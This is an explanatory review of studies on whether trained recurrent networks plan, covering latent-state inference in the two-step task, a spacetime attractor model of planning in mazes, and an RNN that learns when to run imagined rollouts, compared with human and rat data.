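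Akam and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has a kind of world model, since it represents a hidden condition of its environment. But it has no model of which state follows an action. Its rule for choosing implicitly contains the fact that action 2 leads to state 2, and the agent never uses that fact to predict a state. In terms of the four checks, the agent has no separate transition information that it could combine with new rewards or correct when the transitions change.

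Akam and colleagues doubted that most human results came from such rules. People typically complete about 200 trials of the original task, after instructions that explain its structure, and they would need to see many reward changes to discover the link between the place of reward and the right action. The 2018 networks had a million training trials and no instructions. The changes to the task that made planning worthwhile also strengthened this link, so the networks had both the time and the incentive to learn a rule.

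### One trial under both strategies

Suppose 80% of transitions are common, the good state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other state with probability 0.2, and the states swap roles with probability 0.025 per trial. At first, both states are equally likely to be the good one. The agent takes action 1, and a rare transition leads to state 2, which gives a reward.

An agent that uses latent-state inference starts with a probability of 0.5 that state 1 is good. If state 1 were good, state 2 would have paid with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

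(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The good state may switch before the next trial, which raises the probability that state 1 is the good one from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.975 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.215. The expected payout is now 0.215 × 0.8 + 0.785 × 0.2 = 0.33 in state 1 and 0.67 in state 2.

A model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with a value of 0.5 for each state. The reward raises the value of state 2 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 and leaves state 1 at 0.5. The learner then weights the state values by the transition probabilities, so action 1 is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 and action 2 is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

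| After the rewarded rare transition | Latent-state inference | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout in state 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Expected payout in state 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Worth of action 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Worth of action 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Next choice | Action 2 | Action 2 |

The latent-state column lists the value of each action given the agent's beliefs. The agent does not have to compute these values, since it can choose action 2 as soon as state 2 is more likely to be good. A model-free learner would have raised the value of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.75 and repeated that action.

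Both agents switch, but only latent-state inference also changes the value of state 1, which the agent did not visit. This difference can affect choices over several trials. Suppose state 2 gives a reward on the next two visits but not on the third. The model-based learner's value for state 2 rises to 0.94 and then falls to 0.47, just below its value for state 1, which is still 0.5, so it slightly prefers action 1. Under latent-state inference, the missing reward was probably due to chance. State 2 still has a 0.82 probability of being good, so the agent stays with action 2.

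One such choice would not identify the strategy, because a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.2 would also stay with action 2. Researchers must fit each model's settings to many trials and compare the predictions. Akam and colleagues told the two agents apart this way using ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but the differences in fit were small. They warned that real experiments have less data and that animals may mix strategies. Trained networks are easier to study because they can run as many trials as needed and researchers can read their action probabilities directly.

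### What the trained networks had learned

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained RNNs on the two-step task and fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall. On individual trials, however, only the latent-state models predicted probabilities consistent with the networks'.

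The networks' activity fell into groups according to which state the agent had reached and whether it had been rewarded there. Within each group, the activity formed a curve, and position along the curve roughly corresponded to the probability of each action. With more training, the activity moved closer to the latent-state pattern. Ji-An and Mattar call this an "augmented" latent-state representation because the activity also separated trials by their latest outcome.

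Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used a different method and came to a similar conclusion. They measured a meta-RL agent's preference on each trial as

L = log(probability of action 1 / probability of action 2)

and plotted how much L changed after each outcome against its value beforehand. Different learning algorithms produce different shapes in such a plot. In a Bayesian agent, for example, a reward in state 2 and a failure to pay in state 1 have the same effect if they are equally strong evidence. The effect also depends on the current belief. With the probabilities of the worked trial, a reward in state 2 shifts the log odds by 1.30 when the agent is undecided, but by only 0.65 after two earlier rewards there.

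Ji-An and colleagues compared the agent with a Bayesian model that keeps one running number and with two model-based learners, one that keeps one running number and one that keeps two. The agent's plot resembled the Bayesian model's and differed from those of both model-based learners. The match was not exact, because trials with the same preference could lead to slightly different changes, which appeared as parallel lines. The agent's activity still contained traces of the order of past events, which an exact Bayesian agent would have discarded. Mikulik and colleagues suspected something similar in their bandit networks. Earlier in training, the agent resembled none of the known models, so the result applies only to fully trained networks.

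These two studies provide good evidence about how the networks estimate rewards. They are less decisive about whether the networks use a transition model, because an agent could infer the hidden condition and also plan. Let b be the probability that state 1 is good. With the numbers of the worked trial, the two states' expected payouts differ by 0.6(2b − 1), and a planner would calculate that the actions differ by

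Q(action 1) − Q(action 2) = (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6(2b − 1) = 0.36(2b − 1)

This is positive whenever b is above one half, so the planner prefers the same action as an agent that only follows the more probable state. The reference planner in the 2018 study by Wang and colleagues was an agent of this kind, so its close match with their network is compatible with the later findings.

The case for the fixed rule is that it requires less computation. If the transition probabilities never change, the factor 0.8 − 0.2 is constant, and training can build its effect into the weights that turn a belief into a choice. Predicting the next state separately then has no benefit. The two-step results so far therefore give no reason to conclude that these networks plan, although they do not rule it out.

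### Changes that would separate the strategies

Some changes to the task look demanding but don't distinguish a planner from a latent-state agent. For example, an experimenter could place the network directly in state 2 and let it find a reward there, as in the earlier tests with doors and rooms. A planner would then choose action 2, but so would a latent-state agent, because a reward in state 2 is evidence that state 2 is good, however the agent got there.

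Making the two states' rewards independent is a more informative test. Both states can then be good at once, so a reward in state 2 should no longer lower the expected payout of state 1. A network that still lowers its estimate for state 1 is relying on the old link between the rewards. This test would show how a network tracks rewards, but not whether it predicts transitions.

Reversing the transitions tests that. Suppose action 1 now leads to state 2 on 80% of trials, and state 2 is good. An agent with the rule "reward in state 2, so choose action 2" would keep choosing the action that usually leads to the bad state, and would be rewarded on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of trials. An agent that learned the new transitions and planned with them would choose action 1 and be rewarded on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials.

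Stay probabilities need a different interpretation in this version. An agent that learns transition probabilities may conclude after an unexpected transition that the probabilities have reversed. In the worked trial, the model-based learner switched after a rewarded rare transition. If it had updated its transition probabilities with a learning rate of 0.8, it would expect action 1 to lead to state 2 with probability 0.84. Action 1 would then be worth 0.71 and action 2 would be worth 0.70, so it would repeat action 1, as a model-free learner does. Akam and colleagues found that the standard signature weakened in simulated model-based agents as their transition learning rate increased.

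If the reversals occur during training, however, a network could still learn a fixed response to each arrangement. Here there are only four hidden conditions, each with one correct action:

| | State 1 is good | State 2 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 usually leads to state 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Action 1 usually leads to state 2 | Action 2 | Action 1 |

Such a lookup table is harder to learn than the original rule, because the answer depends on both the good state and the transitions. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version of the two-step task with a two-pathway network in which the reversals are announced. Announcing them makes the current transitions easier to identify, but a lookup table could also include the announcement.

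A version of the task with reversals does not force an animal to plan either. Ji-An and colleagues analysed mice on such a task, and the best classical model for a representative mouse was model-free.

An experimenter could test a network on a condition it could not have memorised by training it on three of the four conditions and introducing the fourth only at test, with the weights fixed. A planner that had learned to track transitions and rewards separately could combine them correctly, while a lookup table would have no entry for the new condition. A larger task would make memorising less practical. With five actions that usually lead to five different states, there are 120 ways to pair actions with states and five possible good states, which makes 600 conditions.

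A network trained only on fixed transitions could fail when the transitions are reversed, even if it plans, because it did not learn during training to update its transition model. The transitions need to vary during training so that the network earns more reward by tracking them in its activity.

Varied transitions also make the network's activity easier to interpret. If action 1 usually leads to state 1 throughout the task, a probe that seems to read the predicted state may only be reading the chosen action, because the two nearly always go together. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a related advantage for brain recordings, which is that researchers can distinguish activity that predicts a state from activity that predicts a reward if rewards and transitions change independently. In a trained network, they could then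 alter only the predicted state and check whether the choice changes to match.

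## Networks that represent every step of a future path at once

Networks trained on the two-step task could succeed with a fixed rule because the task had so few hidden conditions. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, used a task with too many conditions to memorise. An agent moves through a small maze in which every place has a different reward at every step, and it receives the full reward schedule before it starts. Jensen and colleagues first hand-designed a network that can plan in such a maze, then trained ordinary RNNs on the task and found a similar design in the trained weights.

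### One group of neurons per future step

The idea for the design came from recordings of the prefrontal cortex. When a mouse or monkey has to carry out a sequence from memory, separate groups of neurons represent the successive steps, and all the groups are active at the same time. Jensen and colleagues combined this arrangement with an attractor network, whose activity settles into one of a set of stable patterns. Fruit flies keep track of their heading with such a network. Neurons for similar directions excite each other and neurons for different directions inhibit each other, so the activity settles on a single direction even when the input is noisy.

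The hand-designed network, called a spacetime attractor, settles on a path. Each neuron stands for one place i at one future step δ. The neuron for place C at step 2, for example, is active when the agent expects to be at C after two moves. The design has four parts:

- Neurons in successive groups excite each other if a single move links their places. These connections copy the maze's adjacency matrix A, in which A_ij is 1 if the agent can move from place j to place i in one move, and 0 otherwise.
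- Neurons within a group compete, because the agent can be in only one place at a time.
- The group for step 0 receives the agent's current location as input.
- Every group receives the rewards that will be available at its own step, one for each place.

The weights therefore contain the world model and the rewards arrive as input, so the network can plan for new rewards without changing its weights.

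Each neuron has a potential z and a firing rate r. In every round of computation, the potential changes by Δz according to

τΔz_{δ,i} = −z_{δ,i} + βR_{δ,i} + log(Σ_j A_ij r_{δ−1,j}) + log(Σ_k A_ki r_{δ+1,k})

R_{δ,i} is the reward at place i at step δ, and β sets how strongly rewards count. The first logarithm measures support from places the agent could have come from, and the second measures support from places it could go next. The constant τ, which is 50 in the hand-designed network, keeps each change small. After every update, the network shifts all the potentials in a group by the same amount so that the firing rates, r = exp(z), add up to 1.

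Once the activity stops changing, the network has reached a fixed point, where

r_{δ,i} ∝ exp(βR_{δ,i}) × (Σ_j A_ij r_{δ−1,j}) × (Σ_k A_ki r_{δ+1,k})

The exponential turns the sum of three terms into a product, so a place is active only if all three factors are reasonably large. If no active place at the previous step leads to it, its activity is zero, however high its reward. The last group has no successor, so it leaves out the final factor. The agent moves to the neighbouring place that is most active in the group for step 1.

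### A corridor with two moves

Suppose four places form a corridor, A–B–C–D. The agent starts at B and must move at each of two steps. The reward is 0.5 for being at A at step 1, 1 for being at D at step 2, and 0 otherwise, and β is 2. An agent that chose the largest immediate reward would go to A and then have to return to B, for a total of 0.5. Going through C to D gives a total of 1.

At step 1 the agent can be at A or C, and at step 2 at B or D. The fixed-point equation gives:

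- A at step 1 ∝ exp(1) × r(B at step 2)
- C at step 1 ∝ r(B at step 2) + r(D at step 2) = 1
- B at step 2 ∝ r(A at step 1) + r(C at step 1) = 1
- D at step 2 ∝ exp(2) × r(C at step 1)

Repeated substitution solves these equations. The table starts with A and C equally active. Each round calculates step 2 from step 1, and then step 1 from the new step 2. The real network reaches the same result through many smaller updates.

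| Round | A at step 1 | C at step 1 | B at step 2 | D at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Fixed point | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The agent goes to C and gives up the immediate reward at A. The reward at D reached the group for step 1 through the link between C and D. If the reward at D falls to 0, the same weights give A an activity of 0.67 and C only 0.33, so the agent goes to A. The standard of four checks requires this kind of adjustment to new rewards.

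### Planning as inference

The update rule comes from an approach called planning as inference, which treats the choice of a path as a problem in probability. It starts with the paths an agent might take if it moved at random. It then asks which of them the agent probably took, given that everything turned out well. Jensen and colleagues make "turned out well" precise with an imaginary yes-or-no signal at each step, whose probability of being "yes" is proportional to exp(βR). Given a "yes" at every step, the probability of a path is

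P(path | all yes) ∝ P(path) × exp(β × total reward along the path)

The corridor has three possible paths. If they are equally likely beforehand, the calculation is short:

| Path | Total reward | exp(2 × reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–A–B | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| B–C–B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| B–C–D | 1 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The exact probability of being at C after one move is therefore 0.76, but the network gives 0.69 because it counts some uncertainty twice. Uncertainty about whether the agent will pass through C makes D less active, which in turn weakens the support for C.

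The exact answer also depends on how the random agent is assumed to move. In the formal derivation, the agent is equally likely to move to each neighbour of its current place. It therefore takes the path through A half of the time, because A has only one exit, and each path through C a quarter of the time. The probability of C then falls to 0.61. Jensen and colleagues used the adjacency matrix instead of the random agent's transition probabilities, partly because they did not want their network to prefer places just for having few exits. They acknowledge that, as a result, the hand-designed network no longer optimises a well-defined objective.

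A standard method, the forward-backward algorithm, would compute the exact probabilities, but it needs three groups of neurons for each future step: one for information from earlier steps, one for information from later steps and one for their product. The spacetime attractor uses only one group per step because it treats the steps as independent, apart from the support they give each other.

This shortcut has a useful side effect when two separate paths are equally good. The exact probabilities would be split evenly between the paths at every step, so an agent that picked the most probable place at each step could end up mixing the two. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, the two paths competed at first, and then the network settled on one of them, which varied from trial to trial. The drawback is that the network can settle on the longer of two paths. It reliably settled on the shorter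 one from a neutral start, but when it started close to the longer one, it stayed with it.

### Why the timing of rewards matters

Jensen and colleagues compared the hand-designed network with two simpler agents on four tasks. One agent learned values by temporal-difference learning, and the other used the successor representation, which adds up expected visits without recording when they happen. In the hardest task, the "reward landscape", each place has a separate random reward between −1 and 1 at each step.

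| Task | Temporal-difference values | Successor representation | Spacetime attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, the same on every trial | Solves | Solves | Solves |
| A new fixed goal on each trial | Fails | Solves | Solves |
| A goal that moves during the trial | Fails | Fails | Solves |
| Reward landscape | Fails | Fails | Solves |

The comparison favours the spacetime attractor, because only this network had separate neurons for each time. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler agents would do better if they treated "place C at step 2" and "place C at step 3" as different states. They expect a successor representation with such states to work well with a moving goal, but are less sure about the reward landscape, where the best path may run close to places with large penalties. An agent that evaluates paths by random movement would undervalue such a path.

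### Training ordinary networks on the same task

The hand-designed network shows that an RNN can plan in this way. To see whether training would produce the same solution, Jensen and colleagues trained five RNNs, each on its own fixed maze. Each RNN had 800 units, every unit could connect to every other, and nothing in the architecture assigned units to places or times. The mazes had 16 places in a 4×4 grid, with walls between some neighbouring places, and each trial lasted six moves.

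Each trial had a planning phase and a movement phase. During planning, the network received its location, the walls and 96 rewards, one for each of the 16 places at each of six steps. This phase lasted five to seven time steps, with ten rounds of computation in each, for a total of 50 to 70 rounds. In the movement phase, the network ran ten more rounds before each move. The reward input was zero during this phase, so the network had to store either the rewards or its plan.

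The training rule made the optimal next move more probable and penalised large weights and high activity. Training ran for 200,000 batches of 200 trials, or 40 million trials. Memorising the trials would not have helped, because even if each reward could take only two values, there would be 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, different reward schedules. The training rule scored only the next move, so the network did not have to represent the rest of its path in any particular form.

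The trained networks made errors only when the best move was close in value to the second best. Their choices also followed long-term value more closely than immediate reward. A planner would be expected to behave this way, but the behaviour could also come from other methods, such as working backwards from the last step to compute how much reward is still obtainable from each place at each time. A network could do this without representing the path it is going to take.

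Jensen and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the agent's future locations from its activity at the end of planning. They tested each probe only on trials that began from a location missing from its training data, so a probe that relied on links between particular starting points and destinations would fail. The probes could still read the future path. While the agent was moving, a probe trained at one time to read the location two moves ahead also worked at other times. As the agent advanced, its plan moved forward through the groups, as it does in the hand-designed network.

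### Finding the maze in the weights

A readable path could still be a by-product of some other computation. Jensen and colleagues looked for the computation itself in the connections. The probes had identified a direction in the network's activity for each place at each future step. If C is the matrix of these directions and W is the matrix of recurrent weights, then

W_eff = C W Cᵀ

gives the strength with which, say, "place 5 at step 2" excites "place 6 at step 3". The analysis left out the connections between the present and the first future step. Training had rewarded the network for choosing neighbouring places, which could have created a match there for a trivial reason.

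The remaining connections between successive steps closely matched the adjacency matrix of the network's own maze, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The correlation with other mazes is high because most pairs of places in a 4×4 grid are too far apart for a single move in any maze, so all the matrices share most of their zeros. The difference between the two correlations is the evidence that each network had learned the walls of its own maze.

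Jensen and colleagues also checked connections across longer intervals, where a successor representation would differ from a one-step model. Connections between steps two moves apart were weaker and matched the places the agent could reach in exactly two moves. The input weights also matched the design, with location feeding into the group for the present and the reward for each future step feeding into the group for that step. The network had transition information in its weights and a route by which rewards could combine with it, which is strong evidence that it passes the first two of the four checks.

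### Pushing the network towards another path

To test causation, Jensen and colleagues set up two paths with the same start and end. Over six moves, the better path was worth 6 and the other 5.1. After the network had settled on the better path, they pushed its activity towards a single place on the other path, at step 2. A weak push had no effect on the plan. A strong push replaced the whole plan with the other path, including the places at steps 1 and 3, which they had not pushed towards. For comparison, they used equally strong pushes in random directions, which should have less effect on an attractor network.

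The result shows that the steps of the plan constrain one another, as they should if the network uses its connections to keep the path consistent. It only partly tests whether the plan affects action, because the reported measure was the path that the probes decoded, not the move the agent made afterwards. The output weights read the next move from the group for step 1, so a different plan should produce a different move, but the experiment did not show this. Jensen and colleagues also found that stronger pushes kept increasing the activity after the decoded path had stopped changing. The strongest pushes may therefore have taken the network outside its normal range, the problem that Grant and colleagues describe.

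When the push ended, the hand-designed network stayed on the worse path, but the trained networks returned to the better one. They seem to have only one stable plan for a given set of rewards, which makes them less likely to get stuck. They also used different directions in their activity to make the plan and to carry it out. *A new theory of planning* (2025), an announcement from Jensen's institute, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, states that the trained network solved the problems "in exactly the same way" as the theory predicted. Given these differences and the longer-range connections, "in much the same way" would be more accurate.

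### New walls without new weights

A network that stores the maze in its weights should have serious trouble with a new wall. In the corridor, a wall between C and D makes A the right choice, but a network with the old connections would still give C an activity of 0.69. To test whether training could solve this problem, Jensen and colleagues trained another set of networks with a different arrangement of walls on every trial. These networks received the walls as input and had to use the same weights for every maze. They performed nearly as well as networks trained in a single maze.

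When Jensen and colleagues repeated the weight analysis in 30 mazes, the effective connections matched whichever maze the network was in. The weights W stayed the same, but the network used slightly different directions of activity in each maze, which changed C and therefore the product C W Cᵀ.

They propose that these networks represent future moves, such as "from C to D at the second move", whereas the earlier networks represented future places. Each move excites the moves that could come before or after it. The weights contain every move that is possible in at least one maze, and the wall input switches off the moves that are blocked in the current maze. In the corridor, the wall would switch off the move from C to D. The fixed point would then give A an activity of 0.73 and C 0.27, and the agent would go to A.

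Three findings support this explanation. Probes could read future moves across different mazes, which was not possible in the networks trained on a single maze. The connections between moves that could follow one another fitted the proposal. And the input for a given wall specifically inhibited the moves through that wall. Together with the performance across changing mazes, this is good evidence that the networks adjust correctly to new transitions, at least when they receive the wall locations as input and don't have to discover them by collision. Training did not always produce the full solution. Jensen and colleagues report that some networks had certain moves fixed in their weights, so the wall input could not switch them off, and that networks with a less accurate model of the maze generally performed worse.

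### Which tasks produced the solution

Jensen and colleagues' comparison of training tasks is the most informative result on when planning emerges. They trained similar networks either to reach a static goal, which changed from trial to trial, or to intercept a moving one. In each task, the reward input was present either throughout the trial or only during planning. The networks did not reliably learn to represent their future path. Only those trained on a moving goal with rewards shown only during planning developed a general representation of future places. The simpler networks tended to represent whether the agent would visit a place at some point in the trial, but not when.

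Networks trained on the reward landscape could solve all three tasks, but those trained on static or moving goals failed on the reward landscape. Even the one kind among them that had learned to represent future places failed, so it probably had not learned the full mechanism.

A static goal makes planning unnecessary for much the same reason that fixed transitions did in the two-step task. An unchanging maze of 16 places has only 16 × 15 = 240 combinations of starting place and goal, so a network can learn a good first move for each. In the reward landscape, a high reward at one place and time provides no information about any other, so the network has to combine many separate reward values afresh on every trial. The penalties on weights and activity favour solutions with smaller weights and less activity wherever these are good enough. Networks trained on the simpler tasks had smaller weights,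 and they were less active on the static-goal task than the network trained on the reward landscape.

The tasks differ in more than one way, however, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. In the landscape task, rewards vary independently over places and times, but they are also graded, and every trial lasts six moves. In the goal task, a goal is either present or absent, and the trial ends as soon as the agent reaches it. Jensen and colleagues point to a parallel in theoretical work on memory for sequences, where separate representations of each step tend to emerge when successive items are only weakly related and many sequences are possible. This supports the view that independence is the important difference.

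Network size also mattered. In networks of 50 to 800 units trained on the reward landscape, the future path became readable at about 300 units, and performance levelled off at about the same size. Smaller networks failed to solve the task. This suggests that no alternative to representing the future path is easy to learn with fewer units, since training might otherwise have found it in the small networks.

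### Imitation and given rewards

Jensen and colleagues trained all of these networks to match an optimal agent's choice at every step, rather than training them on reward. They chose this method because it is more stable, and because they doubt that the cortex learns its representations from scratch by reinforcement. They expect reward training to produce similar networks, but "have not tested this explicitly".

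The maze results show that an ordinary RNN can implement this planning mechanism and that gradient-based training can find it. Whether training on reward alone would find it is still unknown. The bandit experiments are a reason for caution, because Duan and colleagues' network did worse on 50 arms when trained with reward than with imitation.

Unlike agents in the two-step task, the networks also did not have to learn what was rewarding, because they received the correct reward for every place and time. Moves always had their intended result. Jensen and colleagues note that treating the steps as nearly independent may cause larger errors when moves have random outcomes, and they leave that case for future work.

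### The reviewers' doubts

The journal eLife published two anonymous reviews with the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. Both reviewers questioned whether the network is an attractor. One objected that the RNNs ran for very few rounds relative to their units' response time, whereas a true attractor network sustains its pattern for long periods. The other asked whether a planned path would persist without continuing input.

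The published version answers the second question for the hand-designed network with a simulation. After the network had settled on a path, Jensen and colleagues set the reward input to zero, and the activity spread out again around the starting place. The path is therefore stable only while the rewards are present. In the intervention experiment, the trained networks ran for 100 more rounds between planning and the push, or 20 times the time constant of a unit, and their plan was stable. The word "attractor" thus applies in the limited sense that the activity settles for a given input and resists small disturbances. The case for planning does not depend on a stronger sense, because a plan only has to last long enough to guide the moves.

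The first reviewer raised a more basic doubt, suspecting that the reward input already contained most of the plan and that the network might only be processing a sequence of actions present in the input. The published version defines the problem more narrowly, as finding a good path when the rewards are known, and discusses where a brain might get such information. In the corridor, the network still has to work out the route. The input specifies that A gives a reward of 0.5 at step 1 and D gives 1 at step 2, but not that the way to D leads through C, which the network gets from its weights. The doubt is stronger for the moving goal, because the input includes the goal's future positions and the network doesn't have to predict them.

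The second reviewer also asked whether RNNs generally develop some representation of time when a task involves future steps. The best reply is the comparison of training tasks, since networks trained on goals also had to deal with future steps but mostly did not develop the same structure.

The same reviewer thought the short horizon might be the most important limitation, because simpler methods can handle short plans. Jensen and colleagues tested the hand-designed network on longer plans. In 10×10 mazes without noise, it reliably planned 15 moves and sometimes found shortest paths of 30. It had to be given the distance to the goal in advance, so that the reward input could begin at the earliest step when the agent could arrive. Without this information, a strong reward can produce an impossible plan that jumps straight from the start to the goal, and small errors in the connections make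 such jumps more likely.

They also linked two networks to plan a path of 40 moves through a 16×16 maze. One planned a route through seven large regions, and the other planned the individual moves to the next region. The designers had divided the maze into regions themselves. The RNNs that learned their own connections never had to plan more than six moves ahead.

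## Networks that learn when to simulate the future

The maze networks of Jensen, Doohan and colleagues computed for a set number of rounds before every move. The extra computation took no time away from earning reward, so these networks never had to learn when planning was worthwhile. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained an RNN that must learn when to plan. At every step it can either move or run a rollout, an imagined sequence of actions and their predicted results. Each rollout takes time that the network could have used to collect reward.

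### The task and the agent

The task takes place in a 4×4 grid with walls between some squares. The grid wraps around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has new walls and a new goal. The agent receives the positions of the walls but has to find the goal by exploring. It earns a reward when it reaches the goal, then jumps to a random square and can return to the goal for another reward.

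The RNN has 100 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. As in other meta-RL networks, the hidden state has to store what the agent learns during an episode, in this case the goal's location. The network chooses one of four moves or a rollout. A move takes 400 ms, which leaves time for 50 moves per episode. A rollout takes 120 ms and covers up to eight imagined moves, so it saves time if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

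The figure of 120 ms comes from brain recordings in *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, where Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues (2016) estimated that people's brain activity ran through a sequence of four states in about that time. Those sequences are only loosely analogous to the network's simulations, because they ran in reverse order and did not predict which states people chose next. However, the main results held when Jensen and colleagues made each imagined move take 24 ms instead.

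### One decision, step by step

Suppose the agent has already found the goal once and has just landed on a new square, with 8.00 seconds gone.

1. The network receives its location, the walls, its last action and reward, and the elapsed time. It updates its hidden state and selects a rollout.
2. The world model names the most likely goal square, which stays the same for the whole rollout.
3. The network samples an imagined move from its own policy, say "right". The world model predicts the next square, and the program constructs the input that the network would receive there. From this input the network updates an imagined hidden state and samples the next move.
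4. After eight imagined moves the rollout has not reached the goal, so it ends. The agent is still on its original square with its original hidden state, and the clock shows 8.12 seconds.
5. The next input includes the eight imagined moves and a 0 for "goal not reached". This input makes "right" less probable, and the network selects another rollout.
6. The second rollout goes up, up and left, and reaches the goal. The clock shows 8.24 seconds, and the network receives the three moves and a 1.
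7. "Up" is now the most probable action, and the agent takes it. The clock shows 8.64 seconds.

If the agent follows the imagined route, it arrives at 9.44 seconds. If it had immediately gone right and needed five moves, it would have arrived at 10.00 seconds.

### What the designers supplied

The world model is a small feedforward network with 33 hidden units. It takes the RNN's hidden state and the chosen action, and gives each of the 16 squares a probability of being the next location and a probability of being the goal. Training minimises

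L = −Σ (s_i log ŝ_i + g_i log ĝ_i), summed over squares i

where s_i is 1 for the square that the agent actually reaches next, g_i is 1 for the true goal, and ŝ_i and ĝ_i are the predicted probabilities. The training signal therefore included correct answers about locations and goals as well as reward. The RNN's own policy learned by policy gradients, with the usual value estimate and a bonus for varied behaviour.

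The designers also wrote the rollout procedure. In it, the current policy chose the imagined moves, each rollout stopped after eight of them, and the result returned to the network as an extra input. The same function generated full inputs from real and imagined locations. The network had to learn when to run a rollout, how many to run and how the result should affect its next action. The designers treated the rollout as part of the environment and sent no gradients through it, so training could not shape the imagined moves to be informative, and the quality of a rollout was limited by the policy for ordinary movement.

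### When the agent simulates, and what it gains

Jensen and colleagues trained five agents for 8 million episodes each. Each agent therefore trained on at most 3% of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of walls and goal, so most test mazes were new to it. The agents were close to optimal both at finding the goal and at returning to it.

About 30% of the trained agents' steps were rollouts, but at 120 ms each, these took up only about a ninth of the time. The agents ran more of them at the start of a route and when the goal was far away. Early in training, the agents learned to avoid rollouts, which were of little use until the world model was accurate and the network could interpret the results. Rollouts then became more frequent, and later less frequent as the ordinary policy improved. Smaller networks tended to run more of them. A rollout gives the network no new facts about the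 maze, so its benefit depends on how much the network can work out in a single step.

To measure the benefit of rollouts, Jensen and colleagues made the agents run a set number of them just after first finding the goal, then blocked further rollouts and counted the moves needed to return. The agents needed fewer moves as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. In a control experiment, the network ran the same number of steps but received no results from the rollouts, and its performance improved much less. The benefit therefore came mostly from the imagined routes rather than from extra recurrent steps like the DRC agent's thinking steps.

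Timing mattered as well. In a preprint of the study from January 2023, Jensen and colleagues reported the average number of rewards per episode under three conditions:

| Rollouts | Rewards per episode |
|---|---|
| At times chosen by the agent | 7.54 |
| The same number at random times | 6.75 |
| None | 6.54 |

Rollouts at random times recovered only about a fifth of the benefit. The last row does not measure how well an agent trained without rollouts from the start would do, since it might have learned a better ordinary policy.

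In the most direct experiment, Jensen and colleagues sampled rollouts from one hidden state until they had one that reached the predicted goal and one that did not. The network was more likely to take the first imagined move after the successful rollout and less likely to take it after the unsuccessful one. It was also more likely to run another rollout after a failure than after a success.

This response resembles the policy-gradient rule that trained the network. Jensen and colleagues propose that a rollout changes the hidden state h in a similar way:

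Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇_h log P(τ)

Here τ is the imagined sequence, P(τ) is its probability under the current policy, R measures how good the result was, and b is a baseline. They report that the trained network approximates this rule. If so, it does not have to store several routes and compare them, because each rollout improves the policy a little and the next rollout samples from the improved policy. They did not test whether the network could also store more than one imagined route.

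### How far the agent meets the four checks

The agent stores transition information in an explicit, nearly perfect world model, which its designers built in and trained on correct answers. They also programmed part of the evaluation, since the rollout procedure tests whether the imagined route reached the predicted goal, but the network had to learn what to do with the result.

The causal evidence is unusually good. The paired comparison kept the maze, the location and the hidden state the same and changed only the imagined result. The agent could have produced either result itself, so the experiment avoids the unnatural states that can make interventions misleading.

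The agent also adjusted well to new walls and goals, and with rollouts blocked it still earned 87% of its usual rewards. Much of its ability to handle a new maze must therefore come from its ordinary recurrent computation. These experiments did not examine that computation, which could resemble the spacetime attractor or be something simpler.

The experiments show that reward can train a network to control a simulator. The designers supplied most of that simulator, so the experiments do not show that reward alone would produce one.

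### Comparisons with people and rats

Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to people online and analysed data from 94 participants. They also recorded episodes in which the screen displayed the best route, and used those response times to estimate how much of each ordinary response time was spent thinking rather than seeing and pressing keys. Like the agents, people took longer before the first move of a route and when the goal was further away.

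They then moved the agents along each participant's route and recorded how likely the agents were to run a rollout at each square. This probability had an average correlation of 0.186 with the participant's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.272. Controlling for distance reduced the correlation between rollouts and thinking time to 0.070, and also controlling for the move's position in the route reduced it to 0.027. The agents thus reproduce the broad pattern of when people think, but their rollouts explain very little about thinking time at individual decisions beyond what distance and position already explain.

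The comparison with rats concerns hippocampal replay. When a rat pauses, hippocampal neurons that normally fire at successive places can fire in quick succession, as if the rat were running along a route. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed 37 sessions that Widloski and Foster had recorded from three rats. The rats alternated between a "home" well, which stayed the same throughout a session, and an "away" well chosen at random each time, so they could know their destination only before a trip home. The walls and the home well changed between sessions.

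Before trips home, replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often than through other locations. Jensen and colleagues counted a replay as successful if it reached home without crossing a wall. The rat's next move matched the first replayed move after 62.2% of successful replays and 40.3% of unsuccessful ones. The difference was not significant before trips away.

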